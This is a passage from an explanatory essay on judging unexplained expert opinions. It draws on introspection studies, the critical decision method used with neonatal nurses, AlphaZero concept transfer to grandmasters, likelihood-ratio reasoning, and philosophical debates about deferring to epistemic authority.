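The weights might merely reward luck on ten questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested this on 33 studies by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the result on the others. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, on a measure that combines calibration and information. The gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were somewhat better calibrated on the held-out questions. So the method is worth the effort mainly when a wide range would be no help. It also requires seed questions that draw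 on the same skill as the real one, and these are harder to find for a judgment about research than for one about a dam.

### Distant and unprecedented events

A good score is a reason to trust an expert on questions similar to the ones scored. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. The views of the most accurate quarter did not differ consistently from those of the least accurate quarter, so past accuracy couldn't settle whose forecasts about catastrophes to believe.

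Skill in one subject may not carry over even to a neighbouring one. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical forecasts, such as chatbots turning into agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Crowd forecasts generally matched what happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that nobody has yet established how quickly AI forecasters' success declines on less familiar kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

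For very distant forecasts, the best available evidence of their reliability may be how they have changed over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI went from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. A shift of 14 years in about half that time suggests that the first forecast deserved little confidence, but it doesn't show whether the second is right.

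Judgments about rare events are even harder to score. The institute's panel put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly and 2% if it advances slowly. Suppose two experts gave those two figures for the same future. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favor of the expert who said 2% will be 0.98/0.90, or 1.09. That is weaker evidence about which expert to trust than one of the researcher's successful claims provides, and it would take more than seventy years to get.

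*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a new generation of tournaments because long-term debates stall when nobody can reliably weigh the competing claims. These tournaments would keep scoring short-term forecasts while trying out other methods for the long term. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

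## Ask the expert for reasons and interpret the answer

If the researcher has no record to score, her colleague can still ask why she expects his project to fail. Psychologists have found that people often give false reasons for their judgments and sincerely believe them. But they have also found that a patient interviewer can sometimes learn what an expert noticed, even when the expert couldn't say at first.

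### False reasons, sincerely given

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

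They also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution to find was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Once people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of them said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

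Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgment by choosing a cause that sounds plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they reached it. In one experiment, women read a job applicant's file and judged her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each fact had affected their judgments, while other people guessed the effects without seeing the file. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were right about what had affected the judgments of intelligence, but for the other three judgments, the women's reports had almost no relation to the true effects.

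An expert's account of a judgment can be correct just because it is the obvious one. Researchers compared clinical psychologists' and stockbrokers' descriptions of how they weighed their information with weights calculated from their judgments, much as Goldberg did, and found the descriptions partly accurate. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these experts could have given the same answers before seeing a single case, by remembering what their teachers had told them.

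Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the colleague much, because he wants to know what in his plan caused the researcher's doubt.

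More recent evidence suggests that people understand their own decisions better than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature. On average, these weights had a correlation of 0.80 with the weights calculated from the person's choices, whereas 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. The average correlation was 0.86 in a second study with different pairs of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately did clearly worse, so the choosers apparently knew something about their own decisions that an observer couldn't work out.

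But the participants were choosing between features that already had names, and they knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. A researcher who reacts to something odd in how the parts of a plan fit together has no named features to choose from. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially poor at reporting cues that few words describe, such as a tone of voice, and cues that involve something not happening. They also expected reports to get worse with time.

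People's accuracy in the newer experiments ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. So the researcher's belief that she understands her own thinking is weak evidence that she does.

### What the neonatal nurses had noticed

Interviewers can learn more from experts than a direct question reveals. The best-known example is a study that Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published in 1993, of neonatal intensive care nurses who recognized infections before blood tests detected them. A premature baby with sepsis, an infection that spreads through the body, can die if treatment starts late. The nurses sensed when a baby was in trouble, but when the researchers asked how they knew, they couldn't say.

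Crandall and Getchell-Reiter then asked about particular babies. According to Kahneman and Klein, these questions brought out many cues, including some that no nursing or medical text had yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. For example, Klein writes in *Sources of Power* (1998) that adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, but a premature baby may become less so. If a baby who cries every time a nurse lifts it onto the scales is quiet one day, an experienced nurse worries. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would fail to report this kind of cue, where something doesn't happen.

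The grant summary on Grantome describes a plan to turn the interviews into a profile of how nurses decide, and to have experienced nurses and novices evaluate it. Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training program for new nurses, which spread widely through the profession. Kahneman and Klein give no figures on whether nurses who took the program detected more infections.

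Militello (1995) used the same interview method in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study necrotizing enterocolitis, another danger to premature babies. The disease destroys part of the bowel and kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs include a swelling belly, traces of blood in the stool and a change in skin color. Each sign can also have a harmless cause, and most babies on the ward show some of them sooner or later.

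The textbooks listed early and late signs together. The nurses' accounts put them in order:

| What the nurse sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly | Watches for more gut signs and for signs of infection |
| Two or more early gut signs together with signs of infection, such as changed color or activity | Usually tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that they can stop feeding the baby and examine it |
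| Any late sign, such as a hard or discolored belly | Calls the doctor at once |

The interviews had turned much of the nurses' intuition into a list of infection signs that a newcomer could use, but one of the signs, the "look of the baby", still required intuition.

These cues were also only candidates, because nobody checked how often babies who stayed healthy showed the same combinations. We therefore can't calculate the cues' likelihood ratios from the interviews. Nurses at two hospitals agreed on the cues, but a shared belief can be wrong, as the earlier example of bloodletting shows. Militello was surprised that five nurses with one to three years in intensive care gave much the same account as 14 whom their managers considered experts. Perhaps two years is enough to learn the cues, or perhaps the experts had a further skill that the interviews missed. The method has also had limited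 use in nursing. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* describes a search that found 11 articles from eight separate studies.

### How to interview the researcher

The colleague could adapt this method, called the critical decision method, in an afternoon. Militello's interviews each took one and a half to two hours.

1. Write down her verdict on the current plan and her probability before asking for any reasons.
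2. Ask her for one past project that she expected to fail and that did fail. Don't ask how she recognizes bad projects in general, since that invites a theory.
3. Draw a timeline of the project with her, and mark each point where her opinion changed. Militello's nurses changed their assessment 3.8 times per incident on average.
4. Go back to each mark and ask what she had just seen or heard, what she expected to happen next and what would have reassured her.
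5. Repeat this for a project that she wrongly expected to fail, and for one whose failure surprised her. Militello asked every nurse for both kinds of mistake.
6. List the cues according to how worried she was at the time, and ask someone else to do the same from a recording.
7. Look for the cues in projects she didn't mention, including successful ones.

Suppose the interview shows that her worry usually began when a project's main result depended on a measurement that nobody had yet got to work. The colleague's plan has the same feature, so he can look up how other projects of that kind turned out. If most failed, he has a reason he can check and no longer needs to defer to her on this point. If they did about as well as other projects, either her worry was unfounded or its real cause is still unknown.

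Step 5 is easy to skip, but it matters because a cue drawn only from her stories about correct hunches looks perfectly reliable. Those stories leave out projects that succeeded even though the cue was present.

The colleague's questions can also suggest reasons to her. If he keeps asking about the dataset, she may start to remember worrying about datasets. He should ask open questions and leave his own suspicions until the end. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses how to test whether people report their own mental processes more accurately after training in paying attention to them. If such training works, she would do better to note what catches her attention while she reads the next plan than to reconstruct it a year later.

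### When explaining spoils the judgment

Writing down her verdict first preserves it, since giving reasons can change it for the worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* tasters had ranked from best to nearly worst. Students who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler thought these students had given too much weight to whatever was easy to put into words.

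Describing a face can make it harder to recognize later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Of those who described him, 38% picked him out of a lineup, compared with 64% of those who had done something else. Later studies found smaller effects, so in 2014 several dozen laboratories repeated the experiment using the same plan.

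| When people described the face | Fall in correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original experiment, after a 20-minute delay and shortly before the lineup | about 25 percentage points |
| Replication with the same timing | 16 percentage points |
| Replication with the description straight after the video and a delay before the lineup | 4 percentage points |

The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared, and it depends heavily on timing. Describing the face did the most harm when the lineup followed soon after.

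Neither experiment tested experts. A professional taster has better words for jam than a student, so describing it might harm her judgment less. But the dermatologists did worse when they read a list of signs before seeing the photograph, which suggests that experts' judgment can suffer too. A funder who requires reviewers to write a page of reasons before they give a score may get scores that reflect whatever was easiest to write down. It would be safer to ask for the score first and the reasons afterwards, and to keep both scores if a reviewer then changes hers.

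### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

An expert can sometimes pass on knowledge without explaining it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human, but it gives no reasons for its moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract some of what it had learned and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

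AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. When the program searches ahead, it finds a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected one at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

Here *z*ₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ from the rejected one. Many lists of weights would satisfy the inequality, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. They called the result a concept, meaning something AlphaZero was aiming at. To find something AlphaZero was avoiding, they reversed the inequality.

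To find which of these concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each one, then tested it on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these could be built as easily from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

Each grandmaster then tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, or even which puzzles shared a concept.

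| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Schut and colleagues can describe that plan, but they found it hard to say, without oversimplifying, what it had in common with the other puzzles for the same concept.

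The evidence is thin, with four grandmasters and about 50 puzzles at each stage. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so they may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange move. Still, some of them probably learned a pattern that nobody had put into words for them.

The researcher could try something similar. She would mark 30 old plans as promising or doubtful, and her colleague would study them and then predict her marks on 20 more. If he predicted them well, her judgment would follow some consistent pattern, even if neither of them could describe it. The pattern could still be wrong. The grandmasters had good reason to copy AlphaZero because it wins, and the colleague would need to know which of the plans had failed before he had similar reason to copy her.

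### How much a failure to explain should count

If the interview produces nothing, the colleague has learned something about the researcher, and he can estimate how much. Call an expert sound if her verdicts on this kind of question really do separate good cases from bad ones. Suppose that sound experts fail to give adequate reasons 50% of the time and unsound experts fail 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

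0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

so her failure multiplies the odds that she is sound by 0.625. If the colleague thought beforehand that the odds were even, he should now put the chance at 38%. If he was 80% sure of her, he should still be 71% sure. An adequate explanation would have multiplied the odds by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and taken him from 50% to 71%.

The effect on his forecast for his own project is smaller still. Suppose a sound expert predicts failure for 80% of the projects that fail and 20% of those that succeed, while an unsound one predicts failure for half of each. Before asking for reasons, the colleague thinks she is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If 60% of such projects fail, her prediction of failure raises his estimate to 74%. When she can't explain it, he should lower that to 71%, which is still above the original 60%, so he would be wrong to ignore her verdict because it came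 without reasons.

Everything depends on the two failure rates, and nobody has measured them for researchers. They surely vary with the situation. The figures below are invented, but they show how much this could matter:

| Situation | Sound experts who fail to explain | Unsound experts who fail to explain | Effect on the odds | Chance she is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question in the corridor | 50% | 80% | × 0.63 | 38% |
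| A careful two-hour interview | 25% | 75% | × 0.33 | 25% |
| Ten years of argument with peers | 20% | 80% | × 0.25 | 20% |
| A perceptual skill learned from fast feedback | 90% | 95% | × 0.95 | 49% |

An expert's failure to explain a judgment counts more against it when the listeners are her peers, because they share her vocabulary and know what to ask. A physicist who can't explain a doubt to a journalist may only be a poor teacher, but that is a much less likely explanation if she can't explain it to physicists in her own subfield either. The failure also counts more the longer it lasts. Someone who has held a view for ten years has had many chances to put her reasons into words, and so have the people who agree with her. If none of them has managed it, there may be no reasons behind the view.

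An expert's failure to explain should count for almost nothing against her when the skill is like recognizing a sick baby, because even the best practitioners can't fully describe what they see. Fast feedback also lets people learn such a skill without talking about it. It usually leaves a track record, and a good one is better evidence of skill than a good explanation. Most judgments about research are less extreme. A research plan is mostly words and numbers, so an expert should be able to point to the part that worries her, even if she can't say why.

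The colleague should multiply the odds by 0.625 only once, even if the researcher fails to explain herself in three conversations. If she fails on Monday, she will probably fail again on Tuesday for the same reason.

He also needs to know why she is silent. If she declines to answer because her evidence is confidential, her silence doesn't show that she can't explain her judgment, and the calculation doesn't apply. He can ask whether she has a reason she would rather not give, which she can answer without revealing the reason.

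### When the explanation comes too easily

An explanation should multiply the odds by 2.5 only if unsound experts rarely give one, but many of them are very good at explaining their judgments. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses confabulation, in which someone who doesn't know the true answer to a question offers one anyway, with no intention to deceive. The people who praised one pair of identical stockings over another were confabulating. If sound experts gave convincing reasons 50% of the time and unsound ones 45%, convincing reasons would multiply the odds by only 1.1. The expert's confidence in her reasons doesn't help either. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel most certain when a cause was prominent and plausible, whether or not it had influenced them.

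The colleague can test whether a stated reason influenced the researcher's verdict. If she says that the dataset is too small, he can ask what she would think if it were ten times larger. A better test is to show her similar plans with datasets of different sizes, without telling her what he is testing. If she would still put the chance of failure at 90% with a larger dataset, its size was not what worried her. He could also ask someone who has never met her to guess why an experienced researcher might dislike the plan. If the guess matches her explanation, he learns little from the explanation about what she noticed.

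A reason she invented after the fact can still be true. If the colleague checks it and finds that the dataset really is too small, he should change the plan, regardless of what first made her uneasy. But he would be acting on the reason she gave, and if it supports only a 60% chance of failure, he has no more grounds than before to accept her estimate of 90%.

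## Decide how much weight to give the judgment

Suppose the researcher instead tells her colleague that a well-known result his project builds on is wrong. This is a more surprising claim than that his project will fail, and again she can't explain why she believes it. About one in 20 results of this kind turns out to be wrong, so before hearing this he would have put the chance at 5%. How much should he raise that estimate?

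### From 5% to 17%, or to 68%

The colleague needs to know how often the expert rejects wrong results and how often she rejects sound ones. Suppose the rates are 80% and 20%. Among 1,000 well-known results, 50 are wrong and 950 are sound, so she would reject 40 wrong ones and 190 sound ones. Only 40 of the 230 results she rejects, or about 17%, would be wrong.

If she condemns only 2% of sound results, she wrongly condemns 19 instead of 190. Then 40 of the 59 results she condemns, or about 68%, are wrong. The colleague starts at odds of 1 to 19 that a result is wrong and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 40 instead of 4.

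The wrong results she overlooks matter much less. Even if she caught every one but still judged 20% of the sound results to be wrong, he should put the chance that a result she rejects is wrong at only 21%. When a claim is unlikely to begin with, how much weight the expert's judgment deserves depends almost entirely on how rarely she makes such claims falsely.

He probably doesn't know whether her false accusation rate is 20% or 2%. If he thinks the two equally likely, the chance that she is right is 28%, not the 43% he would get by averaging 17% and 68%. An expert with the higher rate condemns 230 results in 1,000 and an expert with the lower rate only 59, so the accusation itself makes it about 80% likely that she has the higher rate. Elga (2006) gives an extreme example in *Reflection and Disagreement*. He would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted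 a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

### What "I'm 90% sure" adds

The researcher may also say how confident she is. Her colleague can treat this like any other remark, and ask how often she says it about wrong results and how often about sound ones. Here are two invented experts:

| What the expert says | Said of wrong results | Said of sound results | Likelihood ratio | Chance the result is wrong, starting from 5% |
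|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bold expert: "I'm certain it's wrong" | 60% | 15% | 4 | 17% |
| A cautious expert: "I have some doubts" | 40% | 1% | 40 | 68% |

The cautious expert sounds much less sure, but her doubts are far better evidence.

If the colleague has a record of the researcher's forecasts, he can correct her numbers directly. In the earlier example, 14 of the 20 claims she made at 90% came true, so he reads her "90%" as 70%. He may have no record for her other numbers. A rough solution is to assume that she exaggerates in the same way everywhere, and to raise her odds to a fixed power:

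corrected odds = (stated odds)^*k*

Her 90% means odds of 9, and 70% means odds of 7/3, so *k* is ln(7/3)/ln(9), or about 0.39. With this correction, her 80% becomes 63% and her 99% becomes 85%. Twenty claims are not many, so the true *k* could easily be closer to 1, the value that means no correction. He should also ask whether she already adjusts for her overconfidence, so that they don't both correct for it.

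The corrected 70% already includes the base rate of the claims in her record. If the new claim is of the same kind, he should stop at 70%. But suppose 30% of the claims in her record would have come true whoever made them, while this one had only a 5% chance. Then he first has to work out what her "90%" adds to a base rate:

(0.7/0.3) / (0.3/0.7) ≈ 5.4

Multiplying the odds of 1 to 19 by 5.4 gives odds of 5.4 to 19, or a probability of about 22%. This holds only if she separates true claims from false ones just as well when true ones are rare, which he would have to check.

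Some experts' judgments deserve more confidence than the experts express. A comment on the post *Local Trust* describes a forecaster who only gives a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. If it always rains after she says 60% and never after she says 40%, a listener should be certain of rain when she says 60% and certain of no rain when she says 40%.

### When the second expert was the first one's student

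The colleague takes the accusation to someone else in the field, who agrees with it. If she reached her view separately and has the same 80% and 20% rates, the likelihood ratio is 4 again, and his estimate rises from 17% to 46%.

But the second expert may be the researcher's former student, who repeats the researcher's verdict nine times in ten and judges for herself only once. When the researcher condemns a result, the student will agree 98% of the time if it is wrong (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) and 92% of the time if it is sound (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.92, or 1.07, so her agreement adds almost no evidence that the result is wrong.

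| Who has spoken | Chance the result is wrong |
|---|---|
| The researcher alone | 17% |
| The researcher and an expert who judged separately, who agrees | 46% |
| The researcher and one former student, who agrees | 18% |
| The researcher and ten former students, who all agree | 28% |
| The researcher and one former student, who disagrees | 5% |

An outsider should give ten students who agree with a researcher less weight than one independent expert, because students may agree without thinking about the result themselves. They disagree only when they have thought about it, so one dissenting student cancels the researcher's verdict completely. An outsider who hears that a whole school of researchers shares a view should therefore ask whether any of them ever disagrees with its founder.

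Experts' judgments can also lack independence even if the experts have never met, for instance if both learned from the same faulty dataset. Before counting a second opinion, the colleague should find out what evidence the two experts share and whether the second had heard the first one's verdict.

### Should her judgment replace his own reasons?

So far the colleague has combined the researcher's verdict with what he already believed. Some philosophers think he should not do this with a real authority. On their view, her judgment *preempts* his reasons, which means that he still has them but no longer weighs them. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarizes a defence of this position that adopts Joseph Raz's account of political authority. For example, drivers who accept the law's authority stop at a red light without weighing the law against their hurry.

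Raz's main argument, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), concerns someone deciding whether to sell shares on a financial expert's advice. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The expert is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. I know nothing else that would tell me when she is wrong.
3. If I weigh her opinion against mine, I will sometimes go against her, and in those cases I will be wrong more often than she would have been.
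4. So I do best if I follow her every time and let her judgment replace mine.

Suppose an expert is right on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person she advises is right on 60, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44 questions, and she will be right on 32 of those. If he always follows her, he gets 80 right. If he overrules her on a random quarter of their disagreements, he gains three correct answers, loses eight, and ends with 75.

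Lackey objects to the last step. Someone who weighs the expert's opinion against his own reasons could still follow her every time, because her opinion always outweighs them. He would also get 80 right, so the argument gives him no reason to stop weighing. Lackey adds that a better policy is to follow the expert except when one is certain that she is wrong. In the example, if he is certain in five of the 44 disagreements, and right in four of those five, he gets 83 right. This policy conflicts with the second premise, but in real life people often know something about when an expert is wrong.

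The feeling of certainty has to be reliable, though. If he is right in only two of the five, he falls to 79.

Lackey also asks what preemption implies when an authority says something outrageous, such as a pastor who tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. If his word has replaced all their other reasons, they have no basis for objecting. Zagzebski replies, in a passage Lackey quotes, with the example of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the physician's authority less than her own belief that this is too many, so he stops being an authority for her. Lackey answers that comparing the two beliefs is weighing them. This seems right. In the calculation above, the same accusation changed both the colleague's estimate and his opinion of the expert, and he couldn't have made those changes without using his own 5%.

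*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds the case of an expert who exploits the trust that preemption recommends. A person who replaces her own reasons with an expert's judgment also sets aside her reasons for suspicion, which makes her easier to abuse.

### Narrower versions of preemption

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a more limited view, on which the expert's judgment replaces the layperson's reasons only when those reasons fall within the expert's domain. An astrophysicist is much better than other people at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing that it is in the sky, so a layperson who can see it need not defer on that point.

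Grundmann also points out that true statements can sound absurd to laypeople. If someone added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and lifted it evenly, it would hang about 1.9 metres (12/2π) above the ground. Most people guess that the gap would be close to zero, and they would reject the correct answer if they rejected whatever sounded obviously false.

The best reason for Grundmann's version is that an expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already. If the researcher has read her colleague's plan, she has taken the size of his dataset into account, and he would be counting it twice if he weighed it against her verdict. But if he knows that his best student is about to leave and the plan doesn't mention it, he should count that. So a listener who weighs evidence carefully will often do what preemption recommends, giving his own reasons no further weight when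 the expert has already considered them.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects Raz's argument for it. An investor must either sell or not sell, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. In the example, the expert and the colleague agree on 56 questions, and the expert is right on 48 of them. If the colleague suspends judgment whenever they disagree, he will hold 48 true beliefs and eight false ones, instead of the 80 true and 20 false he would hold by always deferring. Suspending judgment is better only if a false belief is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a true one is good. Raz's argument therefore works better for deciding whether to run the project than for deciding what to think of it.

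Keren's second objection is that an expert who is merely better than the listener may still be bad. If Al is hopeless at a subject and Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less hopeless, Al has no justification for believing what Sue says. Keren thinks an authority's good reasons also support the listener's belief, so the listener needs grounds for thinking the authority has good reasons.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger considers people who already agree with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. Preemption implies that a student who has worked through a proof should replace her reasons with her professor's word once she hears that the professor accepts it too. That would be strange if she understands the proof. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects both always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's judgment and always adding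 that judgment to them.

### Do these positions require her to give reasons?

Raz's and Zagzebski's arguments imply that the researcher's inability to explain her judgment matters only if it bears on how often she is right. Grundmann gives a case that supports them. A beginner in logic thinks an argument is clearly invalid, but his instructor, who is in a hurry, tells him it is valid and leaves. He ought to believe her. But he knows that she could have explained it with more time and that other logicians could check it. The colleague doesn't know whether the researcher could explain her judgment with more time, or whether others could check it.

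Keren's view is more demanding, but it requires the researcher to have good reasons, which she need not be able to state. The neonatal nurses had good reasons for their worry before anybody helped them put the cues into words. The colleague needs evidence that the researcher also has good reasons, and the researcher's track record can provide it.

Lackey regards reliability as only one part of expertise and wants experts to act as advisors, who offer guidance and can answer questions. On this view, the researcher's failure to explain is a serious fault. Lackey also suggests judging experts by how clearly they explain a subject and how well they listen, since a layperson can assess these qualities without knowing who is right. These qualities are valuable in a hospital ethics consultant, who has to help a family reach its own decision, but they are weaker evidence that a forecast is correct,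 because people can explain a false reason clearly. One can accept Lackey's case for weighing an expert's testimony without accepting that an expert has to be a good advisor.

### Adopting an expert's probability

Other philosophers have tried to state exactly what it means to defer to someone's probabilities. The simplest rule is to copy them. If the forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, the listener's becomes 60%:

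*P*(rain | her probability of rain is *x*) = *x*

Philosophers call rules of this form Reflection principles. Elga says that copying requires deferring to both the expert's judgment and her information. The forecaster may have excellent judgment and lack an important fact, for instance that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she says 5%, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an expert whom one treats this way a guru:

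*P*(rain | she has probabilities *p*) = *p*(rain | *X*)

Here *X* is whatever the listener knows that the expert doesn't. Ned Hall had made a similar change in 1994 to a rule for deferring to objective chances.

If the expert could explain her forecast, the listener might be able to work out how his extra information would change it. Because she can't, he has to tell her the information and ask for a new forecast. The colleague should therefore mention his successful pilot study to the researcher and see whether she changes her 90% forecast. If she doesn't, and he trusts her judgment completely, he should give the pilot no further weight.

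*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) deals with experts who are *modest*, meaning that they aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. The researcher may say 90% but wonder whether the best judge would say the same. Her colleague then can't copy all her opinions. If he supposes that the best judge would say 90%, he is certain of it under that supposition, but she isn't, so they already differ on one question.

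The usual repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that hers were the ones to defer to. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose an expert always gives 80% probability to the false answer to a yes-or-no question, and a listener starts at 50%. He could work out the true answer from her opinions, and so could she if she learned that those opinions were the expert's. The repaired rule therefore counts him as deferring to her, even though he would lose every bet she placed for him at even odds.

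They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to let her make any decision on one's behalf, as if one had given her power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust, which must hold for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*:

E(*X* | her estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

Here E is the listener's own estimate. If he learns that the expert expects at least 20 millimetres of rain, he should expect at least 20 too. The condition is equivalent to his expecting her estimates to be more accurate than his own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

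People trust an expert on some subjects and not on others. *Local Trust* shows that, even within one subject, a listener can trust an expert totally without adopting her exact probabilities. For example, you might think rain is 40% likely before a forecaster, Alice, gives her probability. If you learned only that she was at least 75% confident of rain, you would move to 75%. But Alice is overconfident when she says exactly 75%, so you would move only to 70% after hearing that figure. Before hearing her forecast, you would still rather let her decide any bet about the rain than decide it yourself. You would do better still to hear the forecast and correct it before betting.

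An expert who can't explain her judgment can still meet all of these conditions, because they concern only how her numbers relate to the listener's numbers and to the truth. The colleague needs the checks on learning, simple rules and track records to determine whether the researcher meets the conditions.

### Trusting an expert only partly

Elga thinks that few experts deserve complete deference, partly because we are never certain that we have picked the right person. For other advisers, Elga proposes that listeners ask what chance they would have given the adviser of being right if the two disagreed, before thinking through the disputed question.

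In Elga's argument, two friends who judge horse races equally well disagree about who won a race. Suppose it is reasonable for one of them to stay 70% confident that she was right. If she does the same after many disagreements, she will conclude that she is the better judge without having checked any results. That is absurd, so she should be 50% confident.

One objection is that some answers are plainly mistaken. Suppose two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each and the other $280. Surely the first friend needn't lower her confidence to 50%. Elga replies that the first friend should take account of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, she would have said that if her friend's answer ever struck her as insane, he would probably be the one who was wrong.

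Another objection is that we would have to give up our opinions on most controversial subjects, since able people disagree about them. Elga answers that such disputes usually involve many connected questions, and that people who disagree about most of those questions don't regard each other as equally good judges. This answer is less comfortable than the one about the bill, because it lets a person dismiss critics for disagreeing with her too often.

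To use Elga's rule, the colleague can write down in advance how likely the researcher is to be right if they disagree. He might choose 80% for a disagreement about a schedule, but only 55% for one about a method she has never used. His estimate can also account for her inability to explain her judgment. If he thinks she would be right 65% of the time when she still couldn't explain herself after a two-hour interview, he would use 65%.

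### Her impression and her considered view

The researcher also has to decide what to believe. From her own reading of the evidence, she is 90% confident that the result is wrong. Four competent people in her field have looked at it, and each puts the chance that it is wrong at about 40%. Her *independent impression* is what she would think without counting their opinions, and her *all-things-considered view* is what she thinks after counting them.

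Dorst and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which several people reach different hunches by reasoning and then realize that some of them must have reasoned badly. Roughly, their conditions require each person's final opinion to lie between her own hunch and the opinions of the others. The researcher could end up anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how good a judge she is compared with the others. If she is as good a judge as the four together, 65% would be reasonable.

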